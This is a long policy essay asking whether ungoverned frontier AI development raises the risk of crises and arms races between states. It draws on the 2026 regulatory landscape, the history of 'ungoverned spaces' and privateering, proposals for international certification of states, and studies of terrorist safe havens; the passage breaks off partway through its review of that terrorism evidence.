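# Does Unregulated AI Development Create International Instability?

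## What counts as ungoverned AI development, and what counts as international instability?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about biology and carry out long tasks on a computer, and thousands of products may be built on one trained model. People often argue that building such models without rules endangers peace between states. The reasoning is roughly that places and activities without rules lead to conflict, that states therefore avoid leaving them ungoverned, and that frontier AI is now one of them. The argument depends heavily on what "ungoverned" and "instability" mean, and both words are loose enough to make it look stronger or weaker than it is.

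### Who builds frontier AI, and who could govern it

Developers in the United States and China build most of the strongest models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found no frontier developers in the jurisdictions it studied, which include the European Union. The French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere train general-purpose models, but their estimated training compute falls below the paper's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which comes from Californian law. New York instead uses the developer's revenue, and the US federal government uses a classified test of how well a model can attack computers, so a model can count as frontier AI for one authority and not for another.

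Nearly all AI developers are private companies, and industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models released in 2024. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, Kim (2026) contrasts this with the internet, which grew out of a US Defense Department project and kept its publicly designed protocols after businesses became involved. Kim argues that because governments had no part in building AI's foundations, they have lost influence over the technology and can no longer see where it is going.

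In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) accepts that a few companies decide what to build and when to release it, but he points out that states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves. He also observes that AI mostly speeds up and changes activities that already fall under some jurisdiction, whereas space travel opened up new territory. Data centres are on national soil, and developers are registered companies. So people who call frontier AI ungoverned must mean that the states with authority over it have not used that authority, or that no authority stands above those states.

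Governance here means rules and the bodies that apply them. It exists at three levels: companies' own safety policies, national law (with EU law as a regional version), and international agreement. An ungoverned space is a territory or activity in which no recognised authority both sets and enforces rules. A published rule that nobody can enforce therefore leaves a space ungoverned, though it may still change what people do.

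Chesterman describes the international response to AI so far as fragmented and overwhelmingly non-binding. He cites a 2024 United Nations count in which the seven G7 members had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred other states had joined none. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI in 2024. Eleven states from outside the organisation helped to negotiate it, but Schwab and colleagues note that none were from Africa or continental East Asia. China, one of the two countries that matter most for frontier AI development, was therefore absent.

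### What international instability means

International instability means a raised chance of armed conflict, dangerous crises or arms racing between states. Because this is a probability, neither a decade without war over AI nor a single diplomatic quarrel would be enough to show whether the risk had risen. For unregulated AI development to create instability, the chance must be higher than it would be if the same technology were developed under enforceable rules.

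Writers on strategy usually separate two forms. Crisis instability is pressure to strike first. Suppose a government in a crisis values peace at W, striking first at F and being struck first at S, with W better than F and F better than S. It thinks the rival will attack with probability p. Waiting is then worth pS + (1 − p)W on average, and attacking looks better once

p > (W − F) / (W − S).

With W at 0, F at −50 and S at −100, the government attacks only if it thinks a rival attack is more likely than not. If a new technology makes striking first much more effective and raises F to −20, the government attacks if it puts the chance of a rival attack above 20 percent. The rival can make the same calculation, so each side's fear gives the other more reason to be afraid, even if neither wants a war.

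Arms-race instability develops more slowly. Each side builds arms because the other does, and the chance of war may rise as suspicion grows or when one side expects to fall behind for good. This instability often stems from the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. AI easily fits this pattern because the same model can find software flaws to repair them or to break in, and outside observers cannot readily tell which use a government intends.

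People also use "instability" for wider economic and political disorder, such as mass unemployment, financial crashes, manipulated elections or trade quarrels. Frontier AI may well cause some of these, but any large technology upsets economies, so counting them all as international instability would make the argument almost impossible to refute. Here, international instability therefore mainly means crisis instability and arms-race instability. Wider disorder matters when there is a traceable path from it to a military crisis or an arms race.

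### The rules in force in December 2026

The inventory below includes two American state laws that legislatures have passed but that take effect only on 1 January 2027.

| Rules | Do they bind? | Whom they cover | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, chapter on general-purpose models | Yes | Any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever its seat | European Commission, through its AI Office |
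| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | No | Developers that choose to take part | Nobody |
| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | No | The companies that signed | Nobody directly; perhaps the Federal Trade Commission |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Frontier developers, with most duties on the large ones | State attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | State authorities, with a new oversight office |
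| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2027 | The largest frontier developers | State authorities |
| China, Interim Measures on generative AI | Yes | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Cyberspace Administration of China and other ministries |
| Company safety policies | Mostly no | The company that wrote the policy | The company itself; in California also the attorney general |

The EU has the strongest of these regimes. The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to punish breaches a year later. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers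 of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable class, must also run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. An amending law of July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act, but the duties for general-purpose models already apply, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set on safety and security, which went to developers of some of the most advanced models, and another on copyright and training data. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to the news site Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). These requests are far from penalties, and the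 Act's core requirements are weaker than its fines suggest. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an essay from spring 2026, pointed out that neither the Act nor its guidance specifies how far a company must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction. The Commission's new powers do not by themselves set those standards.

The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). *Recital 24*, from the Act's preamble and available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies the exclusion on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that public international law already governs defence. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still covers a model on general sale when an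 army also buys it. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a German forum on constitutional law, expects legal uncertainty because authorities will struggle to separate national security from public security, which the Act does cover.

The US federal government has chosen voluntary arrangements. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is mainly about cybersecurity. It directed several agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems, and it let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly creates no authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials finished the review framework by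 early August but kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model.

On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord promising internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all of this. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* noted. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, the US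 consumer protection agency, could punish a company for breaking a public promise. This approach is untested and would apply only to companies that had made the promise. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed mandatory audits, incident reports and powers to shut down dangerous systems, but none of these bills had become law by late November, when the lawyer Jonathan Tam surveyed them in *United States*.

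Binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's law will require these reports within 72 hours and carry penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require reports within 72 hours, or 24 if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*, and its yearly outside audits start in 2028. These are disclosure laws, and under the California and New York statutes no official can stop a company from releasing a model, according to Just Security.

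China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that can shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the domestic public, so a laboratory can build a very capable model before these duties apply. Beijing has many other ways to direct Chinese companies, so the exemption does not mean that Chinese laboratories operate beyond the state's control. But a foreign government can learn little from these rules about what those laboratories are doing.

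Companies' own safety policies cover some of what regulation does not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each set out capability thresholds in writing, including thresholds for models that can speed up or automate AI research, and committed to test for them. A company can rewrite its policy at any time. California limits this freedom somewhat, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework risks a civil penalty, but the developer still decides what the framework contains. In spring 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release and gave it only to selected operators of critical infrastructure. Just Security pointed out that no regulator could have required this restriction or prevented a general release.

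### Where the gaps are

The widest gap concerns internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own models before or without releasing them. Product law is based on the assumption that danger begins when a product reaches the market, and an unreleased model produces few of the signals, such as user complaints or press tests, that alert a regulator. Yet internal models often have fewer safeguards and more access. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, mention versions trained to comply with any request, and permissions to change code or launch new training runs. They describe internal use as upstream of public release because it shapes which models a company can release later, and when. OpenAI has set itself the goal of a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

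No court has settled whether EU law covers such use. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, bases the argument for coverage on the Act's definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". The Act exempts systems whose sole purpose is scientific research and development, but Pistillo would treat internal systems as covered unless they strictly fit that exemption. Kwon and Casper also read the exemption narrowly. Still, a developer that uses a model only to design the next model has an obvious reason to invoke it, and if the work happens in California, the words "in the Union" are a further obstacle to coverage.

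California and New York laws explicitly cover developers' internal use of AI models and require summaries of the risk from it. Kwon and Casper found weaknesses in these laws too: the statutes don't define "extensively," the word that determines when the requirement applies; regulators receive summaries without the underlying test data; and no independent party checks the summaries. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) reaches a similar view of how much discretion developers keep over the contents. Such rules can improve safety at home without reducing foreign suspicion, because the summaries are confidential and go to an American state government. The Chinese government learns nothing from them, and the US government receives no equivalent from Chinese laboratories.

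The gap is clearer in military development. The EU excludes it from its rules, the American order deals with models that companies plan to release, and China's measures concern services for the public. Nothing in the inventory sets safety tests or reporting duties for a model that a defence ministry builds for its own use. "Ungoverned" would be too strong a word for military AI as a whole, because the laws of war still apply to how armed forces use their weapons, and governments have their own internal procedures. But military development lacks an outside check, and this is the field where a rival has most reason to worry.

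Rules are hard to enforce on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. EU law covers those with systemic risk, since its exemptions for open-source software do not extend to them, as Arab 48 reports. But an order to correct or withdraw a model works only while the developer controls the copies. After the Chinese company DeepSeek published its model's weights in January 2025, neither DeepSeek nor any government could recall them. Rules for such models therefore have to apply before release. In the United States, federal review at that stage is optional, and the state laws include no power to block a release.

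The last gap is in countries without rules for frontier models, and for now it is largely potential. Schwab and colleagues catalogued provisions in twenty jurisdictions and found that 22 percent were in binding law. Outside the EU, they found no binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Most existing provisions govern those who deploy or buy AI. This does little harm to international stability while no frontier developer works in these countries. It would matter more if companies moved in search of lighter rules, a danger that Chesterman also mentions, or if the cost of building a frontier model fell far enough for many more countries to host one. The gap is more pressing in the United States, which has many of the leading developers but no mandatory federal regime for frontier models.

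### No rules, voluntary rules and differing rules

These cases differ too much to treat as one condition called "unregulated". Military development comes closest to having no rules of the relevant kind. The federal pre-release review is voluntary. Incident reporting rules are binding, but their deadlines differ, at 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

The argument about instability may hold for one of these and fail for another. Where no rules exist, a state has no agreed way to learn what a rival is building or to complain about it, so it can grow fearful on very little evidence. Voluntary rules may keep companies careful for years, then fail when one decides that it is losing its lead by being careful. The others might follow in a race to the bottom, each lowering its standards for fear of losing to the rest. Differing rules are often harmless, as when countries set different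 reporting deadlines. They matter when the difference is large enough to move dangerous work to the laxest country, or when one state applies its law to another's companies. An EU fine on an American or Chinese developer, for example, could start a trade dispute caused by governance itself.

The definition also affects how much regulation is needed. Modest national laws in the United States and China might be enough if only the complete absence of rules is dangerous. But if differing rules are dangerous too, states would need common international standards and a way to verify that others were following them.

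### Two claims that need separate evidence

People tend to conflate two claims in this argument. The causal claim is that a lack of governance in a domain makes international instability more likely. The behavioural claim is that states see this danger and act to set rules for ungoverned domains.

Suppose the American and Chinese governments cannot see how far each other's laboratories have used internal models to automate AI research, and both assume the worst and expand their military programmes. The causal claim would be true, but the behavioural claim could still be false, because each government might refuse to restrain its own laboratories for fear of losing ground. Now suppose hidden research would not have raised the chance of conflict, but both governments came to believe it would and signed a treaty on inspections. The behavioural claim would then be true even though the causal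 claim was false.

The example also shows why a new AI law is weak evidence for the behavioural claim. To support that claim, the law would have to show that a government regulated at least partly because it feared conflict with other states, and the motives on record are mostly domestic. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a sponsor of the Illinois law, had public safety in mind when she spoke of acting "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". The stated purpose of the June order includes American "global AI dominance", which is closer to winning an AI race than to slowing it. The causal claim needs different evidence, namely cases in which the chance of conflict rose or fell with the presence of rules and no other factor, such as an existing rivalry, explains the change better.

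## Why are states said to avoid ungoverned spaces, and how is the argument applied to AI?

The idea that lawless places endanger distant countries entered Western foreign policy in the early 1990s, when the Cold War had just ended and Somalia's government had collapsed. Gerald Helman and Steven Ratner's *Saving Failed States*, an article in the magazine Foreign Policy in the winter of 1992–93, described countries that could no longer function as members of the international community. They saw the danger as regional and largely humanitarian, warning that refugees, unrest and fighting would spill over into neighbouring countries. They proposed that the United Nations take over some of the work of government.

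The attacks of 11 September 2001 made state failure a matter of American national security, because al-Qaeda had used Afghanistan, one of the world's poorest countries, as its base. A year later, President George W. Bush's National Security Strategy held that failing states now threatened America more than conquering ones did. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, recommended that the government identify actual and potential terrorist sanctuaries and have a strategy for each. Many of these were in countries with working governments, such as Pakistan, so officials and analysts began to write of ungoverned territories, areas or spaces instead of "failed states".

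### What the American studies meant by "ungoverned"

In *Ungoverned Territories* (2007), Angel Rabasa and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that works closely with the US military, applied the term to failed or failing states, poorly controlled borders, and parts of working states that the central government does not reach. They compared eight regions on two dimensions. The first was ungovernability, which covered how little the state's institutions reach into society, whether the state has a monopoly of force and controls its borders, and whether other states interfere. The second was how well the place suits terrorists, who need roads and communications, money, cover, and a population among whom they can live, so a desert with no government and no roads is of little use to them.

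The US Defense Department's *Ungoverned Areas and Threats from Safe Havens* (2008), written by Robert Lamb, defines ungoverned areas more broadly, as places where the central government is unable or unwilling to govern effectively and no local authority fully does so. The term also covers under-governed, misgoverned and contested places. The report defines a safe haven as any place or situation in which illicit actors can organise, raise money, train and operate in relative security, and it expressly includes "virtual" havens that are not physical places.

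Frontier AI resembles the "unwilling" half of the definition. The Taliban controlled most of Afghanistan in 2001 and chose to shelter al-Qaeda, so the most famous safe haven was not simply a place without a government. The United States and China are likewise able to restrain their AI developers but have so far done so only in part. RAND had a similar category, "abdicated governance", in which a state decides that controlling a region isn't worth the cost. The "unable" half fits badly because frontier developers need chips, electricity, capital and enforceable contracts, which they find in strong states rather than lawless provinces.

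### Pirates, privateers and mercenaries

The claim that states try to close such gaps has a longer history behind it. In *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994), the political scientist Janice Thomson described how European rulers from the seventeenth century onwards let private parties use force abroad. They hired foreign soldiers, chartered trading companies with their own armies, and licensed privateers, private ship-owners who were allowed to seize enemy vessels. Rulers could share in the profits of these ventures and deny responsibility for any that went badly.

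The arrangement caused trouble for states, because privateers turned to piracy when wars ended and private adventurers drew their home states into quarrels that no government had chosen. During the nineteenth century, states outlawed one practice after another. The major European powers renounced privateering in 1856, and neutrality laws barred citizens from fighting in other countries' wars on their own account. States eventually claimed a monopoly of force beyond their borders as well as within them.

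Thomson's history is often a better source for the argument about ungoverned spaces than the writing on terrorism, because the danger it describes is conflict between states. But it only partly supports the idea that states *avoid* such spaces. Rulers deliberately created the one Thomson describes and profited from it for generations. Thomson does not portray its end as planned, and states acted after long experience of the trouble it caused.

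### The argument in five steps

Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows, with the evidence that each step would need.

1. *Actors in an ungoverned domain can harm outsiders.* A list of terrorists or pirates who used lawless places is not enough. The evidence has to show that they did more damage from there than they could have done from a governed place.
2. *Nobody answers for the harm.* This needs cases in which the victims' government complained and found no authority that was able and willing to stop the culprits, punish them or pay.
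3. *Injured states act alone.* Governments can also absorb a loss, improve their defences or negotiate. The evidence has to show that they often choose coercion instead, and that they do so for want of a common procedure.
4. *Acting alone brings states into conflict.* What counts is a crisis or an arms build-up that began with the unilateral response. A raid that the local government quietly welcomes does not count.
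5. *States foresee this and seek rules.* Negotiating records would have to show that fear of conflict moved governments. Timing matters too, since a treaty signed after the damage is a sign of learning rather than foresight.

Steps 1 to 4 make up the causal claim, and step 5 is the behavioural claim. The causal claim is less likely to be true than any one of its steps, because all four must hold. If each step has an 80 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is about 41 percent (0.8<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.41). A 41 percent chance of conflict would still be alarming, so this doesn't refute the causal claim. But it does mean that proof of harm to outsiders, which is the easiest evidence to collect, falls far short of proving a danger of war.

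### The AI version

For frontier AI, the argument would go roughly like this. A developer in one country builds a model that criminals abroad misuse, that spies steal, or that does damage on its own. The developer's government lacks the legal power to prevent this or doesn't use it. Foreign governments respond with sanctions, cyber operations or a faster programme of their own, and their rivals see the response as hostile. States foresee this, so they agree on common rules.

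This full version is a reconstruction from several writers, none of whom should be credited with all of it. The political scientist Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, comes closest in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022), which is about autonomous weapons rather than frontier AI. Trager argues that if such weapons spread without regulation, victims will find it increasingly hard to tell who attacked them. Someone could kill a political leader or a human rights campaigner without the country concerned being able to identify the killer. Groups under attack may then retaliate against "potential, rather than actual, perpetrators", which starts new cycles of violence. This briefly covers the first four steps, but it is a forecast and depends on rules being able to slow the spread of the weapons or make attacks easier to trace.

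Trager has also argued for international AI rules in several interviews, including the Future of Life Institute's *Robert Trager on International AI Governance and Cybersecurity at AI Companies* (2023), Just Security's *How Should the World Regulate Artificial Intelligence?* (early 2024) and *How Should We Regulate Rapidly Changing AI Technologies?* (2024), a podcast from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation. In these three, Trager's reasons are cross-border harm, competitive pressure and the need for poorer countries to have a voice. He does not claim in any of them that states avoid ungoverned spaces.

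One episode from the 2024 interview resembles the argument on a small scale. The US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report to it whenever a customer trained a large model, even a foreign customer using computers outside the United States. Many governments were upset, and France issued a sharply worded statement. Amazon, which also disliked the idea, suggested that any such reports go to an international body, as happens in finance. As in the argument, one state acted alone to close a gap in its knowledge, others took offence, and common rules were proposed. But the offence was diplomatic and came from an ally, and the proposal for common rules came from a company.

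Other writers make the causal claim without the intermediate steps. According to the editors of The Free Press, the historian Niall Ferguson argues in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026) that the "rapid and largely unregulated growth of AI" has started an arms race between the United States and China. This can happen without anyone being harmed, because each government need only fear what the other might be building. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Trager calls this a possible spiral "in the mind", because AI development is harder to see than missiles or ships and each side has to guess. The five steps therefore describe only one of two routes to instability, the one that begins with harm. Rules that would help with that route, such as liability for damage, may do nothing about the route that begins with suspicion.

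The lack of rules may also explain only part of such a race, because the United States and China would probably compete over frontier AI under any rules weaker than a verified agreement.

### Four reasons for rules above the national level

National laws could in principle close many of the gaps, so the AI version of the argument needs a reason why they won't be enough. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024), which Trager co-wrote, gives four: cross-border externalities, regulatory arbitrage, uneven governance capacity and interoperability.

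An externality is a cost that falls on someone with no say in the decision. Suppose a safety measure costs a country's developers 10 and prevents damage worth 8 at home and 12 abroad. The total benefit is 20, twice the cost, but even a careful, well-informed government would reject the measure if it counted only its own citizens' losses, because the benefit at home is less than the cost.

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to wherever the rules are lightest. If AI developers leave a strict country, it loses the industry but still faces much of the danger, because their models remain available online. Fear of such losses can also lead governments to compete by loosening their rules.

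Governance capacity is uneven because governments differ in skill and money rather than motive. A government may want to test models for dangerous abilities but have nobody who can do it. International rules allow countries to share expertise and rely on each other's tests. Interoperability means that different national rules work together, so a developer doesn't have to repeat the same evaluation in slightly different form for every regulator.

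These reasons don't all support the argument about instability. Externalities support it most directly, because one country suffers from another's choices and has no remedy. Arbitrage could cause similar grievances. Weak capacity matters mainly if dangerous development or misuse spreads to countries that can't supervise it. Poor interoperability wastes money and frustrates companies, which would justify common standards even without any risk of war. Support for international AI rules is therefore broader than support for the idea that their absence leads to conflict.

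### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) make the most detailed proposal in this line of work in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They start from the same problem of harm that crosses borders. People anywhere can use a model online, thieves can copy it exactly, and a pathogen designed with its help could be released far from where it was designed. Computing power and knowledge are also spreading, so they expect actors in many countries to gain access to dangerous capabilities. If each country made its own rules, some jurisdictions would have inadequate rules.

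One proposed remedy is an International AI Organization that certifies states. Members would agree on minimum safety standards for frontier models, write them into national law and apply them to their own companies. The organization would then check whether each state's laws and regulators meet the standards. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell that country inputs such as specialized chips. Societies could still differ on other matters, such as privacy.

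Trager and colleagues would also require a state to put the trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Sanctions usually suffer because each country hopes others will bear the cost of imposing them. With this condition, enforcement would be the default, and governments would need to act together to avoid it.

The models for this are the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Maritime Organization, which set standards for aircraft and ships, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets them for national defences against money laundering and terrorist financing. These bodies assess governments and leave companies to national regulators. The penalty can be severe in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration may close American airspace to flights from a country that breaks the international rules (Trager, 2024).

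The financial body is the most instructive of these precedents because it deals directly with havens for illicit activity. Trager discussed it again in a December 2026 Foreign Affairs article. The G7 created the task force in 1989 with a short paragraph in a declaration, without a treaty. The task force puts countries with poor controls on a grey or a black list, and members must scrutinize transactions with blacklisted countries more closely. Banks that fail to do this risk enormous fines and the loss of access to dollar payments, so they often stop doing business in those countries. Membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to the standards. The task force adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the September 2001 attacks.

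Those numbers are evidence that governments adopted the rules, but not that money laundering fell. A commentator in Fortune (2026) who spent years designing and evaluating the standards calls the system "far from perfect" but credits it with changing behaviour on a large scale, because so many governments and banks shared responsibility that evasion became expensive. The lists also work through banks' dependence on a few financial centres. But the centres of frontier AI are the United States and China, and it is harder to shut out a country whose products everyone wants. Trager answers in the 2026 article that supplies come from many places. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, and South Korea could withhold memory. Trager thinks Washington and Beijing would probably join if their trading partners did.

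Certifying states also helps governments protect secrets. In the Just Security interview, Trager doubted that the United States would let international inspectors into OpenAI's offices, since the visits could spread the technology the rules were meant to contain. Under the certification scheme, national regulators would do the inspections. But this provides weaker assurance. Anyone can read a country's statutes, but a government that felt targeted could keep the law on the books and stop enforcing it, as Trager conceded to the Future of Life Institute.

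The scheme also leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues defend this on the grounds that private companies lead the field, the serious risks will probably appear there first, and military arms control is much slower. They suggest that civilian rules could later serve as a testing ground for military ones. The plan is reasonable for public safety, but it is an incomplete remedy for international instability because it leaves military development ungoverned. Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that AI's problems and the actors involved are too varied for any single global body, and expected several overlapping institutions instead.

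### If states avoid ungoverned spaces, why do any last?

States do not always foresee and act on the danger of leaving an important domain ungoverned. Rulers tolerated privateering for centuries, and there are already large gaps in the governance of frontier AI. The claim that states avoid ungoverned spaces can therefore be defended only with an explanation of when they act.

A simple inequality helps to sort the possible explanations. A government will support rules when

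p × L > B + C,

where p is its own estimate of the chance that the gap will cause serious harm, L is the loss that rules would then prevent, B is what it gains from leaving the gap open, and C is the cost of reaching and policing an agreement. Let L be 100 and C be 5. A country with no frontier developers and a B of 5 will want rules once it puts the danger above 10 percent. A country that hosts the leading developers, with a B of 35, will hold out until the danger passes 40 percent. Both can look at the same evidence, agree on what it means and still disagree about rules.

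A high B means that strong states profit from the gap. The rulers Thomson describes did, and Trager has noticed the same tendency in AI. Trager said in 2024 that European governments found general-purpose models easier to regulate while the companies were foreign, and that some tried to weaken the rules once Europe had promising firms of its own. Trager wrote in 2022 that arms control generally "does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful", and said in the Just Security interview that there is no convincing case of major powers giving up a technology for which they had no military substitute.

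A high C means that agreement has serious drawbacks even for governments that want it. Each side must reveal something about its own work and risk the other cheating. In a 2026 article, Trager sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between Washington and Beijing on the pace of AI development, because each seems to believe it must outdo the other and mutual distrust hampers their talks. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, also blames competition between the two for stalling discussions of global AI governance.

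A low p means governments don't yet believe in the danger. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, argue that governance often follows the perception of an extreme risk, and they cite how fear of nuclear catastrophe helped build public support for arms control. Developed and developing countries also differ sharply over what makes AI dangerous, as Goldberg describes in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, and many poorer governments worry more about being left behind.

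Disbelief is the least convincing of these explanations in the case of the United States and China, the two states that matter most. Their officials met to discuss AI in May 2026, and Kritski and Almeida report that both governments recognise the risks of advanced AI, but neither is prepared to slow down, since each thinks restraint would help the other. This suggests that the right-hand side of the inequality explains their reluctance. More alarming evidence would raise p, but it could also raise B if each government concluded that it must not let its rival get such a dangerous technology first.

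The claim that states avoid ungoverned spaces is easier to defend in a narrower form: states seek rules for an ungoverned domain when those with the power to supply them expect to lose more than they gain from the lack of rules. Unlike the broader claim, this one can be tested against history. If it is correct, rules should arrive when powerful states begin to suffer, and arrive late or not at all where only weaker states do.

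## Do weakly governed territories cause instability beyond their borders?

American officials first made the claim that weakly governed territories cause instability beyond their borders, and their best evidence was al-Qaeda's stay in Afghanistan before 2001. The group vetted and trained recruits in camps there. Its attack on 11 September killed nearly 3,000 people, the Taliban government refused to hand over Osama bin Laden, and within four weeks the United States had gone to war in Afghanistan. These events largely fit the argument that war can follow when a local authority does nothing about harm to outsiders.

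### Al-Qaeda in Afghanistan and Somalia

It is less clear how much the attack depended on the territory. Simons and Tucker (2007), in *The Misleading Problem of Failed States*, accept that the camps helped al-Qaeda but point out that most of the operational work took place outside Afghanistan. They think the plotters could have managed without a haven, as the later bombers of Madrid and London did. The London comparison is weaker than it looks, because two of those bombers had spent time in Pakistan, where British investigators thought they had probably met al-Qaeda members. Bombing a train also takes far less preparation than hijacking four airliners at once. The camps probably made the September 11 attack easier, though nobody can show that it would have failed without them.

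A bigger problem for the causal claim is that the Taliban, who hosted al-Qaeda, governed the areas where al-Qaeda had its main camps. Arsenault and Bacon (2014), in *Disaggregating and Defeating Terrorist Safe Havens*, group Afghanistan with Sudan and South Yemen as state-sponsored havens. To varying degrees, these governments supported the groups in their territory and had the means to remove them. If that is right, a stronger Afghan state under the same rulers would not have made the United States safer.

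Al-Qaeda also tried to establish itself in Somalia in the 1990s, when the country had no working government. *Are 'Ungoverned Spaces' a Threat?* (Patrick, 2010) recounts that bin Laden expected it to make an ideal base. But the operatives who went there knew little about local politics, bandits preyed on them, warlords extorted money, and the lack of roads and services made everything harder. Al-Qaeda gained a firmer foothold only years later, when the Islamist movement al-Shabaab became powerful enough to act as its local sponsor. It had done well in Afghanistan, where a friendly government ruled. The comparison suggests that a host's protection matters more than the absence of a state, though two cases don't settle the matter, especially since bin Laden had ties in Afghanistan from the war against the Soviet Union.

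### Counting terrorists and comparing countries

Simons and Tucker also looked at where terrorists come from. Of 312 foreign fighters captured in Iraq between April and October 2005, one came from Somalia and three from Lebanon, a state that had failed before. Of the 759 prisoners the US Defense Department acknowledged holding at Guantánamo Bay, ten non-Afghans came from failed or arguably failed states. In 2004, 13 percent of the terrorist entities on a US Treasury list operated in failed states.

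These figures suggest that failed states are not the main source of international terrorism, but they don't account for how many people live in those states. If failed states held 5 percent of the world's population, 13 percent would be well above their share. Fighters may also train far from home, so their nationality is a poor guide to where the havens are.

Regression studies provide a baseline by including countries without terrorists. *Incubators of Terror* (Piazza, 2008) covered 197 countries from 1973 to 2003, using a count model because most countries have no attacks in most years and a few have very many. It found that states with chronic failures were more likely to host groups that commit transnational attacks, to have nationals who commit them, and to be targets themselves. *Draining the Swamp* (Piazza, 2007), an earlier study of 19 Middle Eastern countries, came closer to testing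 ungoverned space itself. It linked terrorism to states that could not cope with internal strife, ethnic conflict or "stateless areas" that evade central authority.

But researchers usually count an attack as transnational if the victims are foreign, even when the attacker never crosses a border, as when a Somali bombs a foreign embassy in Mogadishu. George (2018), in *State Failure and Transnational Terrorism*, separated attacks by where the perpetrators came from, using a panel of countries from 1995 to 2013. Failed states suffered significantly more transnational terrorism by their own citizens. They did not produce terrorists who attacked abroad, nor did they attract foreign terrorists. Piazza's finding about nationals may therefore partly reflect attacks on foreigners at home, although the two studies cover different periods. The distinction matters for international stability because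 distant governments have less reason to intervene in a country whose terrorists stay at home.

Defenders of the link have since studied terrorist groups instead of countries. Gaibulloev, Piazza and Sandler (2025), in *Are Resident Terrorist Groups Productive in Weak States?*, found that groups based in weak states carried out more domestic and transnational attacks between 1970 and 2016 than groups based in relatively stable ones. The result held for four measures of weakness: loss of territorial control, difficulty in raising taxes, a weak bureaucracy and vulnerability to violence. Just Security's *Terrorism and the Threat of Weak States* (2025), which summarises this research on more than 600 groups, reports that for each 1 percent of territory a government lost, the lifespans of groups in the country rose by about 1.7 percent. If the relationship were linear, losing a fifth of the country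 would lengthen a group's life by roughly a third.

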